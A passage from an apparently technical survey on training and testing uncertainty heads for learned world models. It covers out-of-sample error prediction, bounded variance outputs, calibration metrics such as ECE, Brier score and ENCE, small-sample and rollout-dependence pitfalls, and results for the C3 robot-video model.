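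The gap can be much wider for the probability of a large error. Suppose the cart's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 3 cm on training data and 4.8 cm on new data, the same 60% increase. The share of errors larger than 5 cm then rises from 10% to 30%. In the extreme case, if the predictor fits every training case to within 5 cm, every label is b = 0, and the head can minimize cross-entropy by pushing q towards zero for every input.

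The direct remedy is to train the head on errors from cases the predictor has not seen. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction). They train a predictor, record its loss on each case in a separate validation set, and fit a second model to predict those losses. They warn that using the training set instead would generally underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and they criticize Yoo and Kweon's loss-prediction method for learning only in-sample errors.

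The error predictor estimates the total expected loss for an input. Lahlou and colleagues subtract an estimate of the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, which leaves the reducible part, or epistemic uncertainty. With squared error, the total is the variance of the noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. If gravel scatters the cart with a variance of 5 cm² and the model's prediction is 2 cm from the true mean, the total is 9 cm² and the reducible part is 4 cm². An engineer deciding where to collect more data needs the reducible part, but a planner that has to avoid a wall needs the total, because gravel can also push the cart into it.

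The noise can be hard to estimate. One option is to repeat the same input several times and measure how much the outcomes vary. If that is impossible, Lahlou and colleagues suggest using the total, without subtracting the noise, as a cautious estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Setting aside a validation set leaves less data for the predictor, so Lahlou and colleagues also describe a cross-validation procedure. It splits the data into K parts, trains a temporary predictor on all but one, and records its errors on the part left out. Repeating this gives many out-of-sample errors without a permanent validation set. These errors may be somewhat too large because the temporary predictors have less training data than the final one.

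Lahlou and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual loss was 0.43 for DEUP, 0.38 for an ensemble of networks, and 0.29 for a method that randomly switches off parts of one network. When collecting errors to train DEUP's error predictor, they had withheld whole classes from the classifier's training, so the predictor had already seen how the classifier failed on unfamiliar kinds of image. On a separate task, predicting how pairs of cancer drugs interact, DEUP's estimates were roughly the right size, while the ensemble's were consistently too small. These results support training on out-of-sample errors, but a rank correlation of 0.43 is modest, and rank correlation does not measure calibration.

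Training an error predictor on out-of-sample errors does not always give the best uncertainty estimates, either. In *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2024) compared DEUP with their own method, which raises a classifier's uncertainty on training images it gets wrong and lowers it on those it gets right. They gave DEUP's error predictor 10% of the data as a validation set, and reported that their method gave better uncertainty estimates. Their method also used held-out data, since they chose which version of the trained model to keep with a validation set.

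### When the predictor keeps changing

A predictor's errors also change when it learns from new data, for example when a robot retrains its world model after each session of trials. Suppose the cart model misses by 12 cm on hard pushes at high speed before training on any, and by 2 cm after training on several hundred. A head that receives only the position, speed and push now has two conflicting targets for the same input. If its training data contains equal numbers of both, minimizing squared error leads it to output their average, 7 cm, which is wrong for both versions of the model.

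Lahlou and colleagues handle this by giving the error predictor extra inputs that describe the state of the main model's training data. These "stationarizing features" can include the density of training data near the input, the variance of a model fitted to that data, and a flag for whether the input was in the training set. The error predictor can then learn to predict a 12 cm error where data is scarce and a 2 cm error where it is plentiful. In experiments that removed some of these features, they found the original input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

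They also get out-of-sample errors without extra work by recording the current model's error on each new case before adding that case to its training data. A robot could do the same with every recorded movement, but the errors would come only from actions it chose to try, so they may not be representative of other actions.

### Rare errors and limited heads

Even a set of out-of-sample errors may contain too few large ones. Suppose 1% of pushes on a stretch of track miss by more than 5 cm, and the head's training data includes 200 pushes from that stretch. There is a 13% chance that none of them is a large miss. If none is, the head has no evidence from that stretch that q should be above zero.

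This shortage may be worst where the predictor is weakest, which is also where the head most needs examples. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, hypothesize that world models hallucinate mostly in regions with little training data, generating futures that look fluent but drift away from the real dynamics.

Designers sometimes resample the training data to make errors more common. Mendes and colleagues use only as many correctly classified images as misclassified ones, because a trained classifier usually gets most of its training images right. The same step would distort the output of a head that predicts a probability. If 2% of cases are large misses and the designers resample until half are, they multiply the odds of a large miss by 49. An ideal head would then output 0.5 where the true probability is 0.02, and 0.84 where it is 0.1.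 The cases keep the same order, and subtracting log 49, or about 3.9, from every logit restores the original probabilities.

A head may also be too simple to represent how errors vary. Suppose large misses occur in 35% of cases on the rough middle third of the track and in 5% of cases on the smooth thirds either side. If the head's logit is a straight-line function of position, its output can only rise, fall or stay constant along the track, so it cannot be highest in the middle. Its best fit is the average rate, 0.15, everywhere.

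A larger head does not always help. Kirchhof and colleagues used a small two-layer head for their image models and found that changing the architecture did not significantly improve results, so head size does not seem to have been their main limit.

### Unfamiliar inputs and limits on the variance

Training constrains a head only on the inputs in its training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) found that the variance predicted by variance heads sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity on unfamiliar states. A sigmoid rules out infinite values, but the head can still output 0.01 for an input unlike anything in its training data.

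The head that Kirchhof and colleagues trained gave higher uncertainty when they blurred images, covered parts of them or added noise, but it gave similar values on familiar and unfamiliar data sets. They concluded that it mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. A head like this could help detect a bad camera image but give little warning that the scene is new.

Chua and colleagues' remedy was to keep the variance between a lower and an upper bound that the network learns in training. If ℓ is the network's raw log-variance, and softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)), they compute

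ℓ₁ = ℓ_max − softplus(ℓ_max − ℓ)

ℓ₂ = ℓ_min + softplus(ℓ₁ − ℓ_min)

and use σ² = exp(ℓ₂). A small penalty pulls the upper bound down and the lower bound up, so that they stay close to the range of variances in the training data. Substituting the first line into the second gives

σ² = exp(ℓ_min) + exp(ℓ_max) · sigmoid(ℓ − ℓ_max),

so the bounded variance is a sigmoid, stretched and shifted.

This sigmoid does not cause the distortion that squashing does, because the Gaussian likelihood still compares σ² with the actual squared miss. The ideal output for an input is still its mean squared miss, as long as that mean lies within the bounds. But with learned bounds equivalent to 1 cm and 6 cm, σ can never exceed 6.1 cm, so it is too small on an unfamiliar stretch where the typical miss is 20 cm. Chua and colleagues report that the bounds helped significantly, but the bounds only prevent extreme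 values and do not ensure that the values between them are correct.

The bounds also depend on the loss that trains them. According to Singh, the four-legged robot's model took its bounded head from PETS, so its loss lowered bounds of this kind on σ.

*MDN-VJEPA* (2026), a world model, has a fixed lower limit on its standard deviation, σ. A floor stops a network trained with a Gaussian likelihood from lowering its loss without end by shrinking σ towards zero on training cases it predicts exactly. But if real errors are smaller than the floor, the stated uncertainty will be too high.

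### Making uncertainty grow with the horizon

Some designers build in an assumption about how uncertainty should change over a rollout. In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) pre-train a world model on videos without recorded actions, using an ensemble that predicts frames at randomly chosen horizons. Their "Horizon-Calibrated Uncertainty" loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with the horizon. After fine-tuning, the model outperformed other methods on several sets of simulated control tasks.

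In many rollouts it is reasonable to expect uncertainty to grow with the horizon, but this is a much weaker condition than calibration. Suppose the cart model's typical error grows from 1 cm at one step to 9 cm at ten steps, while its stated σ grows from 0.1 cm to 0.9 cm. Both grow ninefold, but σ is ten times too small throughout. Error can also shrink with the horizon. If the cart is rolling towards a buffer that will stop it, its position halfway there may be hard to predict, while its final position is almost certain. A loss that rewards growth would then push the variance in the wrong direction.

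Pre-training could improve control performance by giving the model more useful features, so better performance does not show that the variance matches the error. Checking that requires comparing the variance at each horizon with the squared error at that horizon.

*Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) plots a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the model's predictions over 15 video frames, and takes the band's smooth growth as confirmation that the uncertainty is well calibrated. But a calibrated band of this kind should contain 80% of outcomes, and one that contained only 8% could grow just as smoothly. The paper also reports that predicted variance correlates strongly with error, which is evidence that the variance ranks predictions well by their error.

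### When a bounded output is the right choice

A sigmoid is still a reasonable choice for a well-defined event. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 has a logit, so a sigmoid can represent the chance of a miss above 5 cm without scaling or clipping. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps a single extreme miss from dominating an update. The output is also comparable across inputs, because q = 0.2 means the same chance of a miss above 5 cm on smooth track as on rough track. Mei and colleagues use the sigmoid in this way for their robot-video model.

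A head that accepts different thresholds can also recover the information that a single threshold discards. The mean error equals the area under the curve of P(e > s) for thresholds s from zero upwards. On the stretch with equally likely misses of 10 cm and 60 cm, this probability is 1 up to 10 cm and 0.5 from there to 60 cm, so the mean is 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 cm. If the thresholds stop at 20 cm, the area is only 15 cm, the same as with clipping. Sigmoid outputs at many thresholds can therefore describe errors of any size, provided the thresholds extend far enough.

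Replacing the sigmoid with an output that has no upper limit would fix only some of these problems. The head could train on raw distances, which would avoid the distortions from clipping or squashing them into the sigmoid's range. Keeping the sigmoid but choosing a target that already fits its range would also avoid these distortions. Removing the sigmoid would eliminate saturation, though switching to cross-entropy would largely fix that too. But the head would still underestimate new errors if it learned from errors on the training data, and still lack examples of rare misses and unfamiliar inputs. It could also produce the exploding values that led Chua and colleagues to add bounds.

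If an uncertainty head's outputs are too low, comparing them with the predictor's errors on the head's training cases can narrow down the cause. If the outputs are too low on those cases as well, the likely causes are the target, the loss, the size of the head or too little training. If they match the errors on the training cases and are too low only on new ones, replacing the sigmoid is unlikely to help.

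## How is calibration tested on held-out data?

A calibration test compares the head's stated values with the errors the predictor makes on cases that neither of them has trained on. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out, no finite sample can check the definition at every exact value of a continuous output. The usual test therefore groups cases with similar values. For a head that states q, the probability of a miss above ε, an engineer would:

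1. Set aside whole trajectories before any training.
2. Freeze the predictor and the head, and fix ε and the horizon h.
3. Run the predictor on the held-out trajectories and record q and the actual error e for each case, with b = 1 if e is above ε and b = 0 otherwise.
4. Sort the cases by q and divide them into bins.
5. Compare the average q in each bin with the share of cases where b = 1.
6. Plot the second number against the first. For a calibrated head, the points lie close to the diagonal.
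7. Put an interval on each gap to show how much of it could be chance.

Researchers call the plot a reliability diagram. Guo and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a large gap may involve very few predictions. For a head that outputs an estimated error size, u, the steps are the same except that the engineer compares the average u in each bin with the average scaled error, t.

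The data must be split by trajectory because neighbouring steps of a recording are almost identical. A random split of the four-legged robot's data could put one state in the training set and a near copy, recorded 0.02 seconds later, in the test set. The boundaries between recordings aren't always obvious. Singh found that the robot's public data file joins ten 20-second recordings end to end without marking the joins. As a result, 352 of the 9,961 windows that the released code treats as valid start in one recording and end in the next.

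### A worked example

Suppose the cart model makes 1,000 predictions on held-out data, which fall into five bins of 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every prediction in a bin has the same q.

| Stated q | Large misses | Observed rate | Gap (observed − stated) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 0.14 | +0.04 | 0.00 to +0.09 |
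| 0.20 | 60 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.17 |
| 0.40 | 88 | 0.44 | +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.11 |
| 0.70 | 116 | 0.58 | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 |

The head's values are too low in the middle of the range and too high at the top. A planner that stops when q exceeds 0.25 would continue through the third bin, where 30% of predictions miss by more than 5 cm. Only the third and fifth gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce, and the second is borderline. The Wilson score intervals used here, a standard choice for proportions, assume the 200 cases in each bin are independent, which is often false for rollouts.

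Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the sizes of the gaps. If bin k has n_k of the n cases, a stated value q_k and an observed rate o_k, then

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) |o_k − q_k|.

Expected calibration error here is the average gap across the five bins, (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.12)/5 = 0.062. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.12. Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. The maximum is also more sensitive to chance, since one bin with few examples can determine it. Neither number shows whether the head's values are too high or too low, so the table is worth reporting as well.

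Large misses make up 300 of the 1,000 cases. A head that always outputs 0.30 would put every case in one bin with an observed rate of 0.30, so its ECE would be 0 even though it could not rank cases by their risk of a large miss.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, the average of (q − b)², penalizes both faults. When all cases in a bin share the same q, it splits exactly into three terms:

Brier = Σ (n_k/n)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

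where ō is the overall rate of large misses. The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap, and lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how far the observed rates in the bins spread out from the overall rate, and higher is better. The third is the uncertainty due to the base rate, which no head can change. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, cite Murphy (1973) for this classical decomposition.

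| Head | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five values, as above | 0.0055 | 0.0382 | 0.2100 | 0.1773 |
| Always 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

The first head has the better (lower) Brier score, even though its ECE is worse. Its calibration gaps add 0.0055 to the score, while separating the cases subtracts 0.0382.

Total Brier scores aren't comparable between data sets with different base rates. If only 1% of cases were large misses, a head that always output 0 would have a Brier score of 0.01, which looks much better than 0.1773. It is more useful to compare a head's score with that of a constant head on the same cases.

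### Checking a stated standard deviation

For a head that states σ, Levi and colleagues sort the cases by σ and compare two numbers in each bin. One is the root mean variance, RMV, which is the square root of the average σ². The other is the root-mean-square error, RMSE, of the predictions. Their expected normalized calibration error averages the relative gap over N bins:

ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j.

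A bin with a stated error of 2 cm and an actual error of 3 cm contributes 0.5. Because the difference is divided by the stated error, overconfidence counts more than underconfidence. A bin whose σ is ten times too small contributes 9, compared with 0.9 for one whose σ is ten times too large. One badly overconfident bin can therefore dominate the average.

A constant σ can give an ENCE of 0 however poor the predictions are, so a smaller ENCE is not necessarily a sign of better prediction quality, as *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) treats it. Levi and colleagues measure how much σ varies between cases with the coefficient of variation, c_v, which is the standard deviation of the σ values divided by their mean. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) combines ENCE and c_v into one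 score, log|ENCE + 1/c_v|. With an ENCE of 0.1 and a c_v of 0.5, the sum is 2.1, and ENCE contributes less than a twentieth of it. Making σ more variable would improve this score far more than making it more accurate, so it seems better to report the two numbers separately.

*Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021) compares the stated variance with the squared error without dividing. This avoids the lopsidedness but makes the result depend on the unit. Changing the cart's positions from metres to centimetres would multiply the result by 10,000. Laves and colleagues scaled all their targets to between 0 and 1.

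Coverage tests the shape of the stated distribution as well as its width. Kuleshov and colleagues choose several levels p_j between 0 and 1 and find the share of outcomes, p̂_j, that fall below the model's stated p_j quantile. For a calibrated model, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 50% below the median, and so on. Their summary score is

Σ w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²,

with all the weights w_j equal to 1 in their experiments. It is a sum, so it tends to grow as the tester adds levels, and two models' scores are comparable only at the same levels.

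Testing several coverage levels matters because one level can look right by accident. On the stretch of track where the cart model misses by either 1 cm or 6 cm, the ±1σ interval covers 80% of outcomes instead of 68%. The ±1.96σ interval reaches only 5.5 cm, so it also covers 80%, far short of 95%.

Quantiles can also reveal a constant bias that the comparison of squared errors would miss. If the cart model always predicts 3 cm too far to the right, every outcome falls to the left of the predicted median, when only half should.

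Coverage is a poor measure of usefulness on its own, because a wide enough interval covers everything. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which deals with optical pulse signals, therefore pairs coverage with mean interval width.

### Testing the ranking

Spearman's correlation measures how well the stated values order the cases. The tester ranks the cases once by stated uncertainty and once by actual error. If there are no ties and d is the difference between a case's two ranks, then

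ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five cases are ranked correctly except for one swapped neighbouring pair, Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Even an ideal head usually can't reach ρ = 1, because on the rough half of the track, two pushes with the same risk can miss by very different amounts, and no head can predict which will be worse.

Pooling errors from different rollout steps can inflate this statistic. Errors usually grow with each step, so the step number alone may rank them quite well. Singh therefore compares the correlation for an uncertainty estimate with the correlation for the step number. Calculating ρ separately at each horizon would also remove this inflation.

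A discard curve shows what the ranking is worth to someone who can reject predictions. The tester removes the most uncertain cases, a few at a time, and measures the error on those that remain. For the 1,000 cart predictions, the rates of large misses among the remaining cases are:

| Share discarded | Five-value head | Always 0.30 | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 23% | 30% | 12.5% |
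| 40% | 16% | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 9% | 30% | 0% |
| 80% | 4% | 30% | 0% |

The constant head can only discard at random, so its rate stays at 30% on average. The perfect column assumes that every miss is known in advance, so it is a limit, not a realistic target.

Laves and colleagues argue that well-calibrated uncertainty makes it possible to reject unreliable predictions robustly. This is true when a planner uses a fixed cutoff, such as q = 0.25, because the cutoff needs to correspond to a known risk. But a discard curve depends only on the order of the uncertainty values, so a good curve is no evidence of calibration.

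### Bins and small samples

The number of bins can change whether a head appears calibrated. Merging the first three bins of the worked example into one and the last two into another lowers the ECE from 0.062 to 0.042, because gaps of opposite sign partly cancel. With a single bin, the average stated value is 0.29 and the observed rate is 0.30, so the ECE is 0.01.

The choice of bin edges also affects the estimate of calibration error. Many testers use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. If large misses are rare, almost all values of q may fall in the first bin, which averages values as different as 0.001 and 0.09. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that equal-count bins also gave more accurate estimates of calibration error for every binned method they tested.

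Using many small bins has the opposite problem. Observed rates vary by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Even if the five-value head were perfectly calibrated, its ECE would average about 0.021 on 1,000 cases. On 100 cases, with 20 in each bin, it would average about 0.065, which is higher than the miscalibrated head's 0.062 on 1,000. A reported ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins.

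Roelofs and colleagues showed this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 cases and 15 bins. Across a million simulated data sets, the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. To see how the bias affects decisions, they also used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten models. ECE picked the same method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three models, while their own estimator did so for seven.

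That estimator uses as many equal-sized bins as it can before the observed rates stop rising from bin to bin. It assumes that true error rates rise with stated ones, which is reasonable for a well-trained classifier on familiar data. An uncertainty head that gives very low values to unfamiliar inputs could break this assumption, and the estimator might then use too few bins to reveal the problem.

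Another remedy is to subtract the expected effect of chance. For squared gaps, the correction in each bin is o_k(1 − o_k)/(n_k − 1), the estimated sampling variance of the observed rate. In the worked example, this reduces the reliability term from 0.0055 to 0.0047, so most of the measured miscalibration is real. If the same observed rates came from 20 cases per bin, the correction would be 0.0090, larger than the term itself, so the data would not be evidence of miscalibration. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes that its correction for this term matches one already used in meteorology. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers a similar correction for ordinary ECE but calls it a heuristic.

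Checking whether a head is calibrated takes a formal test as well as a corrected estimate of its calibration error. *T-Cal* (2022) applied binomial tests to image classifiers and found no clear relation between the test results and the corrected calibration errors. One such test divides each gap by its standard error under perfect calibration, squares the results and adds them. In the worked example, the total is 31.5. If the cases were independent, a calibrated head would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 tries.

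There is no agreed number of bins for calculating expected calibration error (ECE). Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, report that 10, 15 and 20 are common. They show that calculating ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test data, with a separate straight piece for each bin. Using too many bins therefore overfits the data. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation within the test data.

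ENCE has the same bias. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) showed that, on calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 5,000 simulated cases and 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated σ gets an ENCE of about 5%. Pernot corrects for this by calculating ENCE for several numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of the number of bins, and extending the line back to zero. For a set of predicted molecular energies with a published ENCE of about 5% at 15 bins, this gave a calibration error of about 2%.

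Pernot found in the same data that a few extreme errors can also distort ENCE. An alternative that proved less sensitive is to divide each error by its σ and check whether the variance of these ratios is 1 in every bin.

### Opposite errors that cancel

Sorting cases by stated value can't reveal errors that cancel among cases with the same value. Suppose a head gives q = 0.10 on smooth track and 0.30 on rough track but ignores the horizon. Half the test cases are one step ahead and half are ten:

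| Surface | Stated q | Rate at h = 1 | Rate at h = 10 | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rough | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The pooled ECE is exactly 0, and the head ranks the two surfaces correctly. But at one step its values are too high, by 0.20 on rough track and 0.08 on the other surface, and at ten steps they are too low by the same amounts. A planner using them for ten-step rollouts on rough track would expect large misses 30% of the time, when the actual rate is 50%.

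The remedy is to repeat the comparison within each horizon and region. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) notes that the same statistics work on input features if the tester bins the cases differently. For the cart, the tester could use one set of bins for each speed range. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) warns that even binned estimates are only partly local.

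How a paper defines the error at a given horizon also matters. Singh's figures are cumulative, so the value at h = 100 pools steps 1 to 100. An estimate that is good at early steps but poor at later ones would look better by this measure than if step 100 were scored alone.

Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If a tester checks 20 independent gaps at the 5% level, a calibrated head will fail one of them on average. Singh limits these false alarms with Holm's procedure, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and gradually relaxes it for the larger ones. The tester should also choose the groups beforehand, because a search through enough of them will almost always find one that looks bad by chance.

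### Reused data

Almost any flexible model can look calibrated when tested on its training data. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers that memorize their training set and so reach perfect accuracy and calibration on it.

Testing on training data can make an uncertainty estimate look better calibrated than it is, and the size of this effect can depend on the prediction horizon. Singh compared error with ensemble disagreement on the robot recordings, using models trained with different recordings held out. At 100 steps, the ratio of error to disagreement was 0.65 times as large on the training recordings as on the held-out ones (95% interval 0.58 to 0.73), so disagreement looked better matched to error than it was. At one step, the ratio was 0.92 times as large (0.81 to 1.1), which doesn't show a difference because the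 interval includes 1.

Using the test data to adjust the head causes a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose an engineer tries 20 cutoffs or scalings for the cart's head, and each accepts a different set of 50 test predictions with a true rate of large misses of 10%. There is about an even chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 2% or less. If the engineer keeps that one and reports its test result, the reported rate will be at most a fifth of the true rate.

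Kuleshov and colleagues recommend keeping the data for the final check separate from both the training data and the recalibration data. Laves and colleagues, for example, divided 2,579 images of breast tissue into 1,379 for training, 600 for validation and recalibration, and 600 for testing. The threshold ε should also be fixed before the final check, since raising it from 5 cm to 6 cm can reclassify many large errors as small.

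### Steps in a rollout are not independent

If the cart model makes an error at the third step of a rollout, the fourth step starts from the wrong state and will probably be wrong too. A hundred consecutive misses may therefore come from a single error, and treating them as a hundred independent cases makes confidence intervals far too narrow.

If each trajectory contributes m cases to a bin, and any two cases from the same trajectory have a correlation of r, the standard formula for the number of effectively independent cases is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the 200 cases at q = 0.20 come from ten trajectories, 20 steps from each, and r = 0.5. The divisor is 10.5, which leaves about 19 effective cases. The interval on the observed rate of 0.30 widens from about ±0.06 to about ±0.21. The gap of 0.10, which looked clear in the worked example, could then easily be due to chance.

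The audit of the four-legged robot's model, RWM-U, was limited by its small number of held-out trajectories. Singh rebuilt the model and withheld two recordings from training, but these contained only four non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps each. With 368 predicted steps per trajectory and 45 measurements per step, the four trajectories provided 66,240 individual errors.

Singh compared models on these four trajectories with an exact sign-flip test. The test takes one difference per trajectory, such as one model's error minus another's, and assumes that if there is no real difference, each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus. Four trajectories allow 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns. All four differences have the same sign in two of them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16 = 1/8. Longer trajectories or faster sampling would not lower this minimum. With n trajectories it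 is 2/2ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 6. The four trajectories may also not be fully independent, since they came from only two recordings.

A cluster bootstrap can give intervals that respect this structure. It draws whole trajectories at random, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic for each draw. With four trajectories there are 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, but only 35 are distinct if order is ignored, so the resulting interval is crude. Retraining the model from different random starting points doesn't add test cases. When Singh treated each combination of training run and trajectory as a separate case, the intervals were narrower by a factor of 1.42 on average.

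Singh's first comparison of training and held-out recordings, at one step ahead, was misleading because it used only four held-out trajectories. The ratio of error to disagreement was 1.8 times as large on the training data as on the held-out data, the opposite of what one would expect, and the bootstrap interval, 1.1 to 2.7, excluded 1. With 20 held-out trajectories, the effect disappeared and the figure was the 0.92 given above. Singh got the 20 trajectories by training five versions of the model, each with a different pair of recordings withheld. This uses every recording as a test once, although the five versions share most of their training data.

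Cases can be dependent even across separate trajectories. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) considers models with uncertainty about a factor common to every case. Suppose wear in the cart's motor shifts all its movements by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and gravel adds independent scatter to each movement, also with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The correct σ for a model that accounts for both is 1.4 cm. But on a cart whose motor shifts everything 0.5 cm to the right, 69% of outcomes fall to the right of the prediction instead of 50%, no matter how many trials the tester runs.

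Gopal concludes that calibration error is the wrong test for ensembles and other models that represent uncertainty about themselves. Gopal instead proposes drawing one model from the set, simulating a whole data set from it, and repeating this many times to see whether the real results look typical of the simulated ones. This tests whether the model's beliefs are reasonable, but a planner driving that cart still has to deal with the actual rate of misses. Where possible, testing on several carts would serve both purposes, because the unknown shift would vary between cases.

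### The smallest set of measurements

A claim that a sigmoid head is calibrated needs at least four things:

1. A precise statement of what q means, including ε, the horizon, and how the actions in the test data were chosen. The claim covers only cases like those.
2. A reliability table from untouched trajectories, giving the number of trajectories and intervals that come from resampling them whole.
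3. The same table for each horizon the planner uses, and for any region where an error would be costly.
4. The Brier score of the head beside that of a constant head on the same cases, to show that the values carry information.

For a stated σ, the second item becomes the binned comparison of RMSE with σ, plus coverage at two or more levels. The fourth becomes the mean interval width, compared with that of a constant σ with the same coverage. Discard curves and Spearman correlations are useful additions but can't replace any of the four items.

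The intervals also have to be narrow, because finding no significant gap is weak support when the test could have missed a large one. The tester should state a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. Measuring a rate near 0.20 to within ±0.05 takes about 250 independent cases for each bin at each horizon. Very low values of q need more data for the same relative precision. If a head outputs 0.01, a tester would need about 300 independent cases without a single large miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.01.

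## What have tests of sigmoid heads found?

The most direct test of a sigmoid uncertainty head on a world model comes from C3, a robot-video model by Mei and colleagues at Princeton. Its head outputs a confidence, the probability that an error is within a threshold ε. In the cart example, this is 1 − q. Researchers have also tested related heads on language and image models, but often checked only how well the heads rank cases.

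### How C3 works

C3's video model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. It works on a compressed version of the video, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The head takes features from the video model's second-to-last layer, the robot's actions and the current denoising step, and outputs a confidence for every element of the compressed video. Mei and colleagues built three versions:

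| Version | What the head predicts | Output | Loss | Correlation of confidence with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | whether the error is within one set ε | sigmoid | Brier score | −0.373 |
| Variable threshold | whether the error is within an ε given as an input | sigmoid | Brier score or cross-entropy | −0.172 |
| Multi-class | which of many ranges the error falls in | softmax | cross-entropy | positive; −0.130 with ranges up to 0.2 |

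The softmax extends the sigmoid to several options, giving them probabilities that add up to 1. The variable-threshold version trains on 28 thresholds between 0.1 and 1, spaced more closely below 0.3. The multi-class version uses the same thresholds as the edges of its ranges.

Generating a complete video for every training update would be slow, so Mei and colleagues label the errors of single denoising steps instead. For one step from a given starting point, the error in the model's output is proportional to the error in the resulting compressed video, so they only have to rescale the threshold. But a finished video takes many steps, each starting from the result of the last, so errors could build up in ways the training labels do not capture, much as they do in a rollout. The tests on finished videos are therefore especially important.

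The threshold is also in the units of the compressed video, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in centimetres. Mei and colleagues found that error in the compressed video correlated at 0.73 with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. A planner would still need information about how an error in a given element affects the position of the gripper or an object.

### Calibration on familiar scenes

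Mei and colleagues tested C3 on 110 held-out trajectories from the Bridge data set and 83 from DROID. Bridge contains recordings of a WidowX 250 robot arm in 24 environments, filmed by a fixed camera. DROID uses a different arm and three camera views, and covers a wider range of tasks.

On DROID, the variable-threshold version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 and a maximum calibration error of 0.174. Stated and observed probabilities differed by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 17 in the worst bin. On Bridge, the fixed-threshold version had the lowest ECE of the three versions and the maximum errors were similar, but the paper shows these results in a chart without listing the values. Mei and colleagues suggest that a head that must handle many thresholds may be slightly less well calibrated at any one of them.

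A gap of 7 points matters little to a planner choosing between confidences of 0.5 and 0.9, but it could badly mislead one that accepts at most a 5% chance of a large error.

When C3 was miscalibrated on Bridge, it was mostly underconfident. Elements given a confidence between 0.3 and 0.7 were accurate more often than that confidence implied, and the variable-threshold version was also underconfident at thresholds of 0.3 and below. Mei and colleagues consider this suitable for safety-critical uses. It would make a planner stop more often than necessary, which is usually better than stopping too rarely. The published calibration errors pool the frames of each video, so they do not show whether later frames have the same bias as early ones.

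Averaging over thresholds may also make calibration look better than it is at the thresholds that matter. Mei and colleagues averaged over ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and report that almost all errors are below 1.0. At a threshold of 1.0, nearly every element counts as accurate, so a head that always outputs a confidence of 1 would be almost perfectly calibrated. If the three loosest thresholds contributed nothing to an average ECE of 0.073, the other seven would average 0.10. The paper includes a reliability diagram for each threshold on Bridge, which helps, but it does not compare C3 with a head that always outputs the same confidence.

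The calibration errors also have no confidence intervals. The number of trajectories (110 and 83) is a better guide to the amount of independent evidence than the very large number of elements in them.

### What changed the calibration

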